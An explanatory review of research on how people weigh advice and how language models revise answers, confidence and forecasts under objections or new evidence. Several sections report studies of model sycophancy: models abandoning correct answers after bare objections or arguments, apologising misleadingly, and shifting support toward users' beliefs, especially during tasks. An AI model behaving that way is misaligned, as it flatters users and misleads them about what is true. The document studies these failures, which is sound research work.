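In the usual experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists measure her response by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) includes a sample question in which a participant thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser says 1830. If she changes her answer to 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two estimates, which means she gave the advice a weight of 0.27. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own estimate, and 1 would mean she adopted the adviser's.

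That was also the average weight in Yaniv's first study, in which 30 students answered 15 questions about historical dates and earned a bonus for accuracy. The computer drew each piece of advice at random from the answers of similar students. Of the 30 students, 28 gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Yaniv and Kleinberger had called this tendency egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Their participants could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both. They were also quicker to lower their opinion of an adviser than to raise it.

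People should give advice less than half the weight when they know more than their adviser, and more than half when they know less. If the advisers are similar people chosen at random, these cases should roughly balance, and the average weight should be about half. Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight of only 0.27, so as a group they used it too little, even if some of them were right to ignore it.

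*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data from 17,296 participants and found a higher average weight of 0.39. People gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers whose descriptions suggested high quality, 0.37 to those with neutral descriptions, and 0.32 to those who seemed low in quality. The article is inconsistent about whether the small gap between the last two groups could be due to chance. The true average may be below 0.39, because the researchers found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published.

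In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining other people's. Participants had received the same feedback about past accuracy in both situations, so they seem to have understood the value of averaging but not applied it to themselves. Yaniv suggested that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's, which fits his finding that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. Soll and Mannes found that neither this explanation nor an inflated view of one's own ability adequately accounted for the discounting.

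People also give less weight to advice that is far from their own view. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky found that participants shown two, four or eight opinions at once heavily discounted those furthest from their own. Some caution is reasonable, because if you think a town is 10 miles away and someone says 80, one of you has probably made a large mistake. But it could be you, and people who drop whichever opinions are furthest from their own ignore that possibility.

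### The same average can hide different habits

An average weight of 0.27 could mean that everyone moves about a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that people keep their own answer 73% of the time and adopt the adviser's 27% of the time. The second habit is much worse. If both people are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors are independent, moving 27% of the way on every question reduces a person's average squared error by 39%. Switching between the two answers without knowing which is better doesn't reduce it at all.

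*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarises four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009). In close to half of cases, people either kept their own estimate or adopted the other person's outright. They took a simple average of the two in about a fifth of cases and weighted them unequally in the rest.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model how people respond to advice as two decisions. People first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. Someone who starts at 150, hears 163 and settles on 155 has compromised with a weight of 0.38, the fraction of the distance they moved toward the advice. In each of the three datasets the researchers modeled, the weights peaked at 0 (declining), at 1 (adopting) and at a point in between. They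 also found that individuals differed substantially.

Separating the decisions helps explain some odd results. In one study, people estimating distances between European capitals gave little weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate. According to the model, they often declined such advice altogether, perhaps because such a small change didn't seem worth making. In another study, people used advice from algorithms more than advice from humans, mainly because they adopted it outright more often, not because of how they compromised.

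*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a newer meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applies the same model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied a lot, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised. This is compatible with Soll and Larrick's results, since they counted both declining and adopting as choosing.

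### When is it better to choose one opinion?

Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the participant's guess of 1905 was 36 years too late and the adviser's guess of 1830 was 39 years too early. Their average, 1867.5, is off by only 1.5 years. Errors can cancel this way only when the two people disagree. Soll, in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*, calls disagreement "the engine of the wisdom of crowds". He observes that people like the idea of consulting advisers with different perspectives but don't expect the disagreement that results.

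If one person is much more accurate than the other, averaging their estimates may do more harm than good. Bednarik and Schultze's equations show how much each strategy changes a person's error variance. In the table below, 1 is the variance of her first estimate, and lower numbers are better. The calculations assume that neither person is biased and that their errors are independent.

| Response to advice | Equally accurate adviser | Adviser with four times her variance | Adviser with a quarter of her variance |
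|---|---|---|---|
| Keep own estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adopt the advice | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Take the average | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Give the advice a weight of 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Give the advice the ideal weight | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The ideal weight is never 0 or 1, because even a poor adviser's estimate contains some information. It is 0.5 for an equally accurate adviser, 0.2 for the worse one and 0.8 for the better one. A weight of 0.27 is close to ideal for someone who really is much more accurate than her adviser. At that weight, someone with an equally accurate adviser gets about four-fifths of the possible improvement, and someone with a much more accurate adviser gets just over half.

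Choosing the better of two estimates beats simple averaging when one person's error variance is more than three times the other's, or a typical error about 1.7 times as large. But this assumes that the person choosing knows who is more accurate. With the fourfold difference in the table, she would have to pick the more accurate person more than 92% of the time for choosing to win, and few people know their advisers that well. Choosing compares more favorably when both people share a bias, since averaging can't remove an error they both make.

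The main finding of *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Soll, 2013) is that averaging opinions does better than "chasing the expert", or adopting the opinion of whoever seems most knowledgeable. People tend to prefer chasing, which can work well in some circumstances. Weighting two opinions unequally is a good compromise for someone with a rough idea of who is better. If she is wrong about that, she loses less than she would by relying entirely on the wrong person.

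These results are about estimates, and they need some care when applied to a disagreement about a fact. Yaniv's students were often guessing to within a few decades, so a date in the middle was a sensible answer. But if the woman says that Spain and Portugal signed the treaty in 1494 and her friend says 1512, the average is 1503, which neither of them believes. She should compromise by moving some of her confidence from 1494 to 1512.

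The weight of advice would not show such a change, because it records only the final answer. Someone whose confidence falls from 90% to 69% but who still says 1494 has a weight of 0, the same as someone who ignored the objection. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader found that advice can significantly raise people's confidence, which suggests that people take in more of it than their revised estimates show. They warn that this can do harm, because most people are already overconfident and become more so when an adviser agrees with them.

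## What do language models do when a user objects?

Language models usually keep their answer when a user objects without giving a reason, although some still change it often. Their confidence follows the evidence less well. A single contrary opinion can change that confidence far too much or hardly at all, depending on whether the model's earlier answer is visible, whose opinion it is and what the user wants done.

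### From counting reversals to measuring confidence

Early tests counted how often models changed their answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Developers train assistants on records of such preferences, which could teach a model to agree with users.

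Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged models' answers with short messages such as "Are you sure?" and "My teacher told me this answer is wrong." They left out tasks on which a model did little better than chance, because changing a guess doesn't lower accuracy on average. Models reversed their answers about 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%, according to a summary by Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. The drop in accuracy was smaller than the reversal rate because abandoning a wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy and sometimes raises it.

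A count of reversals, like the weight of advice, misses any change in confidence that leaves the answer the same. It includes a drop from 51% to 49% but not one from 95% to 55%.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, told models to defend one side of a debate and then replied "I do not agree with your argument" four times in a row. Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence, so a model with no other reason to change should keep its position. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, changed sides an average of 2.63 times per conversation, while the 72B version, about ten times larger, averaged 0.02. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.08 and its reasoning model o3-mini 0.01. But the researchers had told the models which side to take, so these figures partly measure how well the models followed instructions.

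A language model first learns only to predict text. Later training seems to create much of its tendency to yield when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Models with only the initial training rarely gave up a stated answer after an objection, but every version with further training sometimes did. Hong and colleagues saw a similar difference in small models. After one objection, the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its position 94% of the time, while the version trained to follow instructions did so 45% of the time. The gap almost vanished in the 70B models, so further training doesn't always make a model give way.

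Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An objection as informative as the friend's in the treaty example would lower 60% confidence in an answer to 27%, so the model should change that answer, but it should keep one held with 99% confidence. A model that abandons both equally often is not weighing the objection against its earlier confidence.

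Arguments can overturn many correct answers even in advanced models. In *Who Flips?*, researchers gave models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Seven frontier models changed their answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. This failure differs from yielding to "are you sure?" because an argument might contain something the model hadn't considered, but the model should still have found the flaw.

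### Apologising without backing down

Alnasser and colleagues examined what models write when they stand by an answer or give it up. They asked 14 models 210 questions that called for a fact, an explanation or advice on seven subjects, including health, law and history. They then challenged each answer in several ways. Some challenges disputed the claim, from a mild "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Others attacked the model's sources, its reasoning or its right to give advice.

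This produced 32,340 replies. An AI judge coded each one on four layers: what happened to the original claim, whether the model kept its authority or deferred to someone else, how it treated the user socially, and what support it gave. The results for the claim were:

| Original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Maintained | 65.0% |
| Modified, for example by softening it | 18.4% |
| Abandoned | 15.1% |
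| Replaced with a different claim | 1.5% |

Replacement may be rare because the researchers' example challenges criticise the answer without proposing another, so the model has no obvious alternative to adopt.

Models validated users much more often than they changed their claims. About 85% of replies validated the user, and a third contained an explicit apology. The share with an apology rose from 22.5% after mildly worded challenges to 42.4% after strongly worded ones. Yet 59% of the replies with an apology kept the original claim, compared with 68% of those without one. An apology is therefore a poor sign that a model has changed its claim, and a user who mistakes it for a correction may trust an answer that is still the same.

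Models differed widely in how often they abandoned a claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and the small DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Capability doesn't explain all the variation, since Qwen2.5 7B abandoned only 1.8% of its claims, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a much newer model, was among the three least likely to maintain theirs.

Models referred users to a doctor, lawyer or other outside authority in 28% of replies to challenges about advice, compared with 6% for facts and 3% for explanations. For health advice the figure was 57%. Telling a model that it wasn't qualified to advise lowered the share of claims it maintained by 6.7 percentage points, the largest drop from any type of challenge. Backing off may be reasonable in some of these cases, because a model can be right about a drug and still be the wrong source for a decision about taking it.

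On questions of fact, models were nearly always right to keep their first answer. About 96% of first answers were correct, and the researchers challenged correct and wrong answers alike, so an objection did not indicate whether an answer was correct. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how readily models give up wrong answers.

The 18% of claims that models modified come closest to graded updating, but this figure is also among the least certain. Two human coders agreed on the label for the claim in 69% of a sample of replies. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers asked only whether the model had kept or dropped its claim. Where the two coders agreed on one of the four labels, the AI judge chose the same one only 45% of the time. Readers evidently find it hard to tell from wording alone how far a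 model has backed down, because a softened sentence could reflect a large loss of confidence or just politeness.

### How far does contrary advice move confidence?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) first asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak in Thailand. They measured its confidence directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after adjusting those probabilities to match its accuracy.

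A second prompt then told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. The adviser's answer either agreed with the model's, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could combine any stated accuracy with any answer. They also either showed the model its own first answer or blanked it out. The model then answered again, and they measured its new confidence in its first choice.

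A language model's only record of a conversation is the text in its prompt, so hiding its first answer removes all memory of it. Researchers couldn't run this experiment on people, who remember what they said a moment ago.

The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of advice, accuracy and visibility. The model's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the figures were 85% and 39%. Showing the model its own answer, without any advice, raised its confidence about 21 percentage points above the correct level.

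Several follow-up experiments suggest that Gemma tends to keep an answer because the answer is its own. When the researchers showed Gemma a wrong answer to a very easy question as if Gemma had given it, the model corrected it most of the time, so it wasn't just copying the visible answer. When they attributed the visible answer to a different model, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed answers in 33% of cases when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden.

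### Too much weight on disagreement

The adviser's stated accuracy makes it possible to calculate the correct response. Suppose the model is 80% confident in one latitude, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses the other. The adviser is 7/3 times as likely to do this when the model is wrong as when it is right. The model's odds should therefore fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, and its confidence to 63%. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 90%.

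When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence moved an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, and 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. In this example, those averages would lower its confidence to 37% or raise it to 91%. The rise would be almost exactly right, but the drop would make Gemma switch to the adviser's answer when it should still prefer its own.

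The same error appears in the points at which Gemma switched. With only two options, a rational model should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Correct switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
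| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually gave up an answer it was 70% confident in when an adviser described as 50% accurate disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss on a two-way question. Some of these changes may be random, since the model also changed some hidden answers without advice. But randomness can't explain why the switching point rose so far above the adviser's stated accuracy.

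Gemma's switching rate also dropped sharply around these points. Below the threshold it nearly always followed the adviser, and just above it, it rarely did. The drop was in the wrong place, but its sharpness isn't a fault. A perfectly rational model would also change its answer abruptly when its confidence in the first option fell below 50%, even if its confidence had been falling gradually.

In a normal chat, however, the model's earlier answer stays in the conversation, so the visible condition is more realistic. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 percentage points too low when the answer was hidden, but 9 points too high when it was visible. The boost from seeing its own answer more than offset its overreaction to the advice. After the researchers subtracted that boost, opposing advice still had twice the correct effect.

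We therefore can't conclude from the figure of 2.58 that chatbots yield to objections too easily in conversation. Two large errors in opposite directions can produce a reasonable average, but they won't cancel in every case, so a model may keep a wrong answer in one chat and drop a correct one in another.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment to visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement, but they couldn't test this in o1-preview because OpenAI didn't provide its probabilities. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so both errors may be larger or smaller in current models.

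The results also suggest sycophancy isn't the whole explanation. The advice came from another model, so Gemma had no user to please. A sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, not just disagreement, and Gemma hardly overreacted to agreement. Kumaran and colleagues think training on human preferences might still have made the model too deferential to anyone who contradicts it.

### Does it matter that the opinion is the user's?

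*BASIL* compared the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third party's. It asked models to estimate, for example, how an unfinished negotiation would end or whether an action was morally acceptable. One version of each prompt gave no opinion, one said that a named third party expected a particular outcome, and one presented that expectation as the user's own, with the words "I believe".

GPT-4o-mini responded mainly to the opinion itself. A third party's view raised its log-odds by 0.32, and attributing the view to the user added only 0.08. Starting from 50%, it would have moved to 58% for the third party and 60% for the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have moved to 52% and 54%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, hardly reacted to the third party, but the user's opinion would have moved it from 50% to about 76%. That last figure depends heavily on the method, since asking each question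 five times reduced the extra effect of the user from 1.16 to 0.35 in log-odds.

The comparison assumes that the user and the third party are equally likely to be right. This is fair for the experiment, because it gave the models no reason to trust one more than the other. In real conversations, a user asking about her own negotiation probably knows things that a stranger doesn't, so a model should give her opinion more weight.

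Deference can move a model closer to the correct probability by accident. If the evidence in a prompt supports 70% but a model reaches only 60%, a user who says she expects the outcome might move it to 68%. The model's error shrinks, although its reasoning has not improved. *BASIL* contains many such cases. The user's opinion generally reduced the error when a model had moved too little on the other evidence, and increased it when the model had already moved too far.

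In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler influence, the effect of talking to the person being judged. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven open models received each story in pieces and estimated the chance that the forum had blamed the poster. In the passive version, the models only read the pieces. In the active version, another AI played the poster, and the model replied as an adviser after each piece.

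The models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they were talking to her. The bias was strongest early on, when the facts were still vague, and in the largest models it shrank as more evidence arrived. It made final estimates worse when the poster was at fault and better when she wasn't, so most models' average accuracy changed little and would not have revealed the bias on its own.

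The final estimate did not clearly depend on whether the poster blamed or defended herself, but the advice did. Models reassured the self-critical posters and showed more one-sided sympathy for the defensive ones. A small Llama model told one poster, who was at fault and had apologised, that she had done nothing wrong.

A similar test asked seven models to judge how urgently patients needed care in 100 medical cases. Conversation led five of them to assign the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower, even when the patient described the symptoms accurately. The two largest models showed no clear drop.

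The user's presence may not be the only cause. In the active version, the other AI also reworded the facts, and the conversation included the model's own earlier replies. Kumaran and colleagues found that models become more confident in answers that are visible to them, so a model that begins by reassuring someone may become more confident in that reassurance. *BayesBench* doesn't separate these explanations. It also covers only older open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Its other tests, on coins and film ratings, measure how models respond to evidence rather than to people.

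### The Pander Score

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) introduces a newer measure that covers more recent models. It measures how much a model's support for a claim, in ordinary replies, depends on what the user seems to believe. Each conversation is one message and one reply, so the user never objects, but the test measures the same tendency to move toward the user, and does so on a graded scale.

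The study began with 349 claims on subjects such as nutrition, history, politics and the paranormal. For each claim, two AI models wrote about 32 realistic messages from users who doubted it, believed it or had no view. The same models then judged how strongly each message, and each reply to it, supported the claim. They did this by estimating what its writer would consider a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. For the claim that the earth is flat, a message asking "Is the earth flat?" scores 50%, and one asking how to explain the earth's flatness to friends scores about 80%.

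For each claim, the researchers fitted a line through the results:

log-odds in the reply = a + b × log-odds in the user's message

The constant a allows for some claims being more plausible than others. The slope b measures how far the model follows the user. The Pander Score is 100 times the average slope across all the claims, giving more weight to those with more usable messages. With a score of 20, a model's log-odds move a fifth as far as the user's.

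The ideal score is zero because the researchers tried to remove everything that would justify a change. They chose public questions on which an ordinary user is unlikely to have information that the model lacks, and told the AI models writing the messages not to include new evidence. They also dropped any message in which either of two AI judges found new evidence. The remaining messages convey only the user's attitude. For example, the model already has the information that many people believe in ghosts, so a message from one more believer has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

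A slope of zero would be the wrong target for many real objections, because the model would ignore useful information. The friend in the treaty example disputed wrong answers more often than right ones, so his disagreement was evidence. A user who says that a shop on her street has closed is also likely to know.

Botas and colleagues tested 18 models in two settings. In conversation, the user mostly wanted an answer. In the other setting, the user gave the model a task that took a claim for granted, such as writing a report. For these tasks, the researchers counted only messages for which two AI judges were confident that the truth mattered. This rule would exclude a request for debate talking points but include a doctor's request for a discharge report based on a doubtful reading of the symptoms.

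The table shows the scores of the developers' flagship models in August 2026. Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% probability when the user seems to give it 20%. The "30% becomes" columns show the probability, calculated from the model's average slope, that it would state to a user who gives the claim 80%.

| Model | Score in conversation | 30% becomes | Score on tasks | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
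| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 31% | 19 | 42% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 33% | 17 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 34% | 18 | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 34% | 24 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 39% | 34 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 40% | 65 | 72% |
| Inkling | 18 | 41% | 45 | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 48% | 70 | 75% |

In conversation, the best of these models hardly followed the user, but all 18 did worse when they had a task to complete. Models often wrote what the user asked for without mentioning that the premise was doubtful. For example, when a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. A model can therefore avoid endorsing a doubtful claim without refusing the task.

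### How far to trust the scores

The AI judges seem to read support for a claim reasonably well. In a test with 100 claims ranging from clearly false to clearly true, the typical reply fell in the expected range 96.5% of the time. When the judges scored the same replies for a claim and for its opposite, the two probabilities added up to within about 3 percentage points of 100%. Their scores also correlated with the typical human rating, at 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for users' messages.

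The check for new evidence has less support. The AI judges flagged very few messages, as expected if the writers followed their instructions. But of the 77 messages that people also rated, the judges flagged one and the people flagged five different ones. Many of the human raters found the task confusing, which may explain the disagreement better than errors by the judges.

The ranking of models is much more reliable than the exact scores. It barely changed when the researchers used different judges or removed one of the seven subjects. But in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by one AI model than on those written by another. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 is an average over both sets, so the model may still be influenced by users' opinions when they are phrased in certain ways.

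Averaging across subjects can also hide errors in opposite directions. Claude Fable 5 moved toward the user's opinion on moral claims (a score of 17) and the paranormal (11), but slightly away from it on social science (−8) and nutrition (−6). Moving away is also an error, because the user's opinion is still influencing the answer.

Botas and colleagues point out another way to score well without good judgment. A model that never changed its mind would score zero, but it would also ignore a user who brought excellent evidence. Because the researchers removed such evidence from their test, this model would get the same score as one that responds only to good reasons.

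## How well do language models revise forecasts when evidence arrives?

Language models often revise their forecasts too little or too much. Small models reading news headlines seemed to revise too little, while much larger models revised too much when given experimental data. The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters, but accuracy is only indirect evidence of how well they revise.

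### Headlines and the Metaculus crowd

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a test made of 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a news story. A model first made a forecast as of the day the question appeared, without any news. In a separate prompt, it made another as of the day the story came out, with the story included. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast between the same two dates. They used the crowd instead of the final outcome because a 30% forecast can be a correct reading of the evidence even if the event then happens.

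The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three had extra training in reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often moved in the right direction but not far enough, though their figures on direction are weaker than that suggests. They sorted every change into up, down or none, so random guessing would match the crowd a third of the time. When the models stated probabilities, they matched it only 22% to 35% of the time. The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the story should raise, lower or not change the forecast, and the best one matched the crowd 49% of the time.

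The evidence that the changes were too small is also indirect. The main measure of size uses the squared gap between the model's change and the crowd's, so a change 10 points too small scores the same as one 10 points too large. But the models' forecasts were further from the crowd's after the news than before, as would happen if they stayed mostly the same while the crowd's moved. The two larger reasoning models also favored "no change" when asked only for a direction.

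Rounding could explain some of this. The models had to give their probabilities as whole numbers from 1 to 10, while the crowd's forecast can move by a single percentage point. A model whose estimate rises from 61% to 64% has to answer 6 both times, which counts as no change.

### Is the crowd's change a fair standard?

The change in the crowd's forecast is a rough standard because the model and the crowd often saw different information. To find relevant news, Yuan and colleagues treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the previous week and kept the one most similar to the comment. The model saw only the article's title and headline, and the crowd may have been responding to something else.

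A bigger problem is that the crowd's change reflects everything that has happened since the question appeared, while the model is usually given one story. Suppose a crowd lowers its forecast that a parliament will ratify a treaty from 40% to 15% after four months of bad news. If a model given only the latest headline goes from 40% to 36%, that may be the right response to that headline.

Yuan and colleagues also gave the reasoning models all the matched stories in order. The two larger models then matched the crowd less often, falling from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%, so missing news was probably not the main problem. They evidently had trouble combining several headlines. EvolveCast is therefore good evidence that small models use news badly, but much weaker evidence that their main fault is underreaction. It also doesn't show how today's best models would do.

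### A forecaster that keeps a running summary

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives much larger models a better way to handle a stream of evidence. Its system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, keeps a "belief state" consisting of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. At each of up to ten steps, the model reads the latest search result, rewrites the belief state, and chooses whether to search again, open a page, fetch data or submit its forecast. The system normally averages five independent runs. Despite the system's name, the model writes down each new probability without calculating it by Bayes' rule.

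One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run, the model's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% when its first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast jumped to 65% after the model read about the president's order and Google's decision to change its maps, and it stayed there for seven steps. The model then submitted a forecast of 28%, because it had finally considered that WorldAtlas used fixed images that someone would have to edit by hand.

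The site didn't make the change in time, so the run ended closer to the truth than the average of all five runs, which was 57%. But its forecast moved erratically, with a total movement of 0.78, including the final drop to zero, compared with the 0.25 expected of a rational forecaster starting at 50%. One question can't prove that the model overreacted, but its three revisions of 45, 60 and 37 points were much larger than a typical superforecaster's. The model had already found the relevant facts before the last revision and had no new information when it made it.

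### Does the running summary help?

Murphy tested the belief state by removing it, so the model could still see its earlier searches but no longer kept a running probability and summary. The table shows the effect on Brier scores (lower is better) for questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

| Model | Without belief state | With belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.089 | 0.050 |
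| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.077 | 0.082 |

The two Gemini models improved a lot, while GPT-5.4's small decline could be due to chance. On questions about data series, such as share prices, the belief state made little difference to any of the models.

The belief state may have helped by reducing noise. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between runs on the same market question fell from 9 percentage points to 3. GPT-5.4's forecasts became neither steadier nor more accurate. In the IARPA tournament, lower noise was also the main advantage of better human forecasters. Murphy notes that the belief state might instead have helped the models write better search queries.

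In another experiment, the system discarded older search results and kept only the latest belief state and the newest result. On the 92 questions where both versions finished every run, this version scored slightly better than the one that kept the older results, though the difference could be due to chance. The belief state apparently contained most of what the model needed.

These comparisons don't show that revising step by step is better than reading everything at once, because the model searched in steps every time. Samanta and colleagues compared the two directly, but with coin flips instead of news. They gave models the same flips either one per turn or all in a single prompt. A rational forecaster would end with the same estimate either way. Small models sometimes gave visibly different estimates, but the gap was smaller in larger models.

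Murphy also tried replacing the model's judgment with Bayes' rule. For each search result, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical that result would be if the answer were yes, and how typical if it were no. The program used their ratio as a likelihood ratio. On 80 questions with the same evidence, the starting probabilities had a Brier score of 0.273. The best version of the formula improved that to 0.235, but the model's own revisions reached 0.175.

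Even that version worked best when it gave each search result about a third of its calculated weight on the log-odds scale. Search results often repeat one another, so treating each as new evidence counts the same information more than once.

### How accurate are the best AI forecasters?

Murphy tested the full system on 400 questions dated October and November 2025 from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The system had the best overall score of those compared, although its lead over xAI's Grok 4.20 could be due to chance. Murphy also compared the system with a baseline that used no language model, only market prices and historical base rates. On questions about data series, the system scored 0.278 and the baseline 0.348. On market questions, the scores were 0.052 and 0.068, a difference too small to rule out chance.

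This was a backtest, so the events had already happened and, unlike in a live competition, the system could have been exposed to the answers. Murphy blocked later information, but a check still found some in 1.5% of the search results.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found that superforecasters still outperformed the best model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, they had probably lost that lead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

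Metaculus runs a separate contest between its professional forecasters and AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best individual humans still had an edge, and professionals took the top four places. But de Neufville shows a bot in first place in a different competition, the Metaculus Cup, on August 20, 2026.

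In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He is less sure about conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Answering them requires judging how far a piece of news should move a forecast.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated very little. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the age of the human forecasts and planned to collect new ones in fall 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but its point about updating is good. A system can read the latest news and make an excellent forecast from scratch without revising an earlier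 one.

Systems can also revise their forecasts by following market prices. Dominus (2026) calculated that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August had reliably beaten the market prices they received. The 527 include the superforecasters' median forecast, so this weakness isn't unique to AI.

Good Judgment thinks this dependence on market prices makes AI systems prone to overreact when markets do. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets shifted sharply toward pricing in an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. A system that closely followed prices would have made the market's mistake, but one example chosen by a company with a stake in the comparison can't show how often this happens.

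### Moving too far on experimental data

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found clearer evidence of overreaction. They gave five advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, problems such as finding the best protein variant or the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model picked three to ten candidates to test, then saw their results from an existing dataset.

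The models didn't state probabilities, so the researchers had another language model read their reasoning. For each option, such as a particular solvent, it estimated how likely the first model thought that option was to be part of the best candidate. These estimates agreed fairly well with the candidates the models chose, with a correlation of 0.76.

Akke and colleagues then compared how far the models' beliefs moved to how much their uncertainty fell. The two should match on average, but movement was greater in every round. Beliefs moved about three times as far in the first round of results as in later ones. A large first move isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model with no data has the most to learn, but this one was larger than the fall in uncertainty justified, so the models were giving the first few results too much weight.

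Akke and colleagues corrected for the apparent movement that errors in measuring the models' beliefs would add, and still found too much movement. The models also overreacted when the researchers replaced chemical names with generic labels, and when they disguised the whole problem as a choice among things like cars, trees and animals. Knowledge of chemistry therefore can't explain the overreaction.

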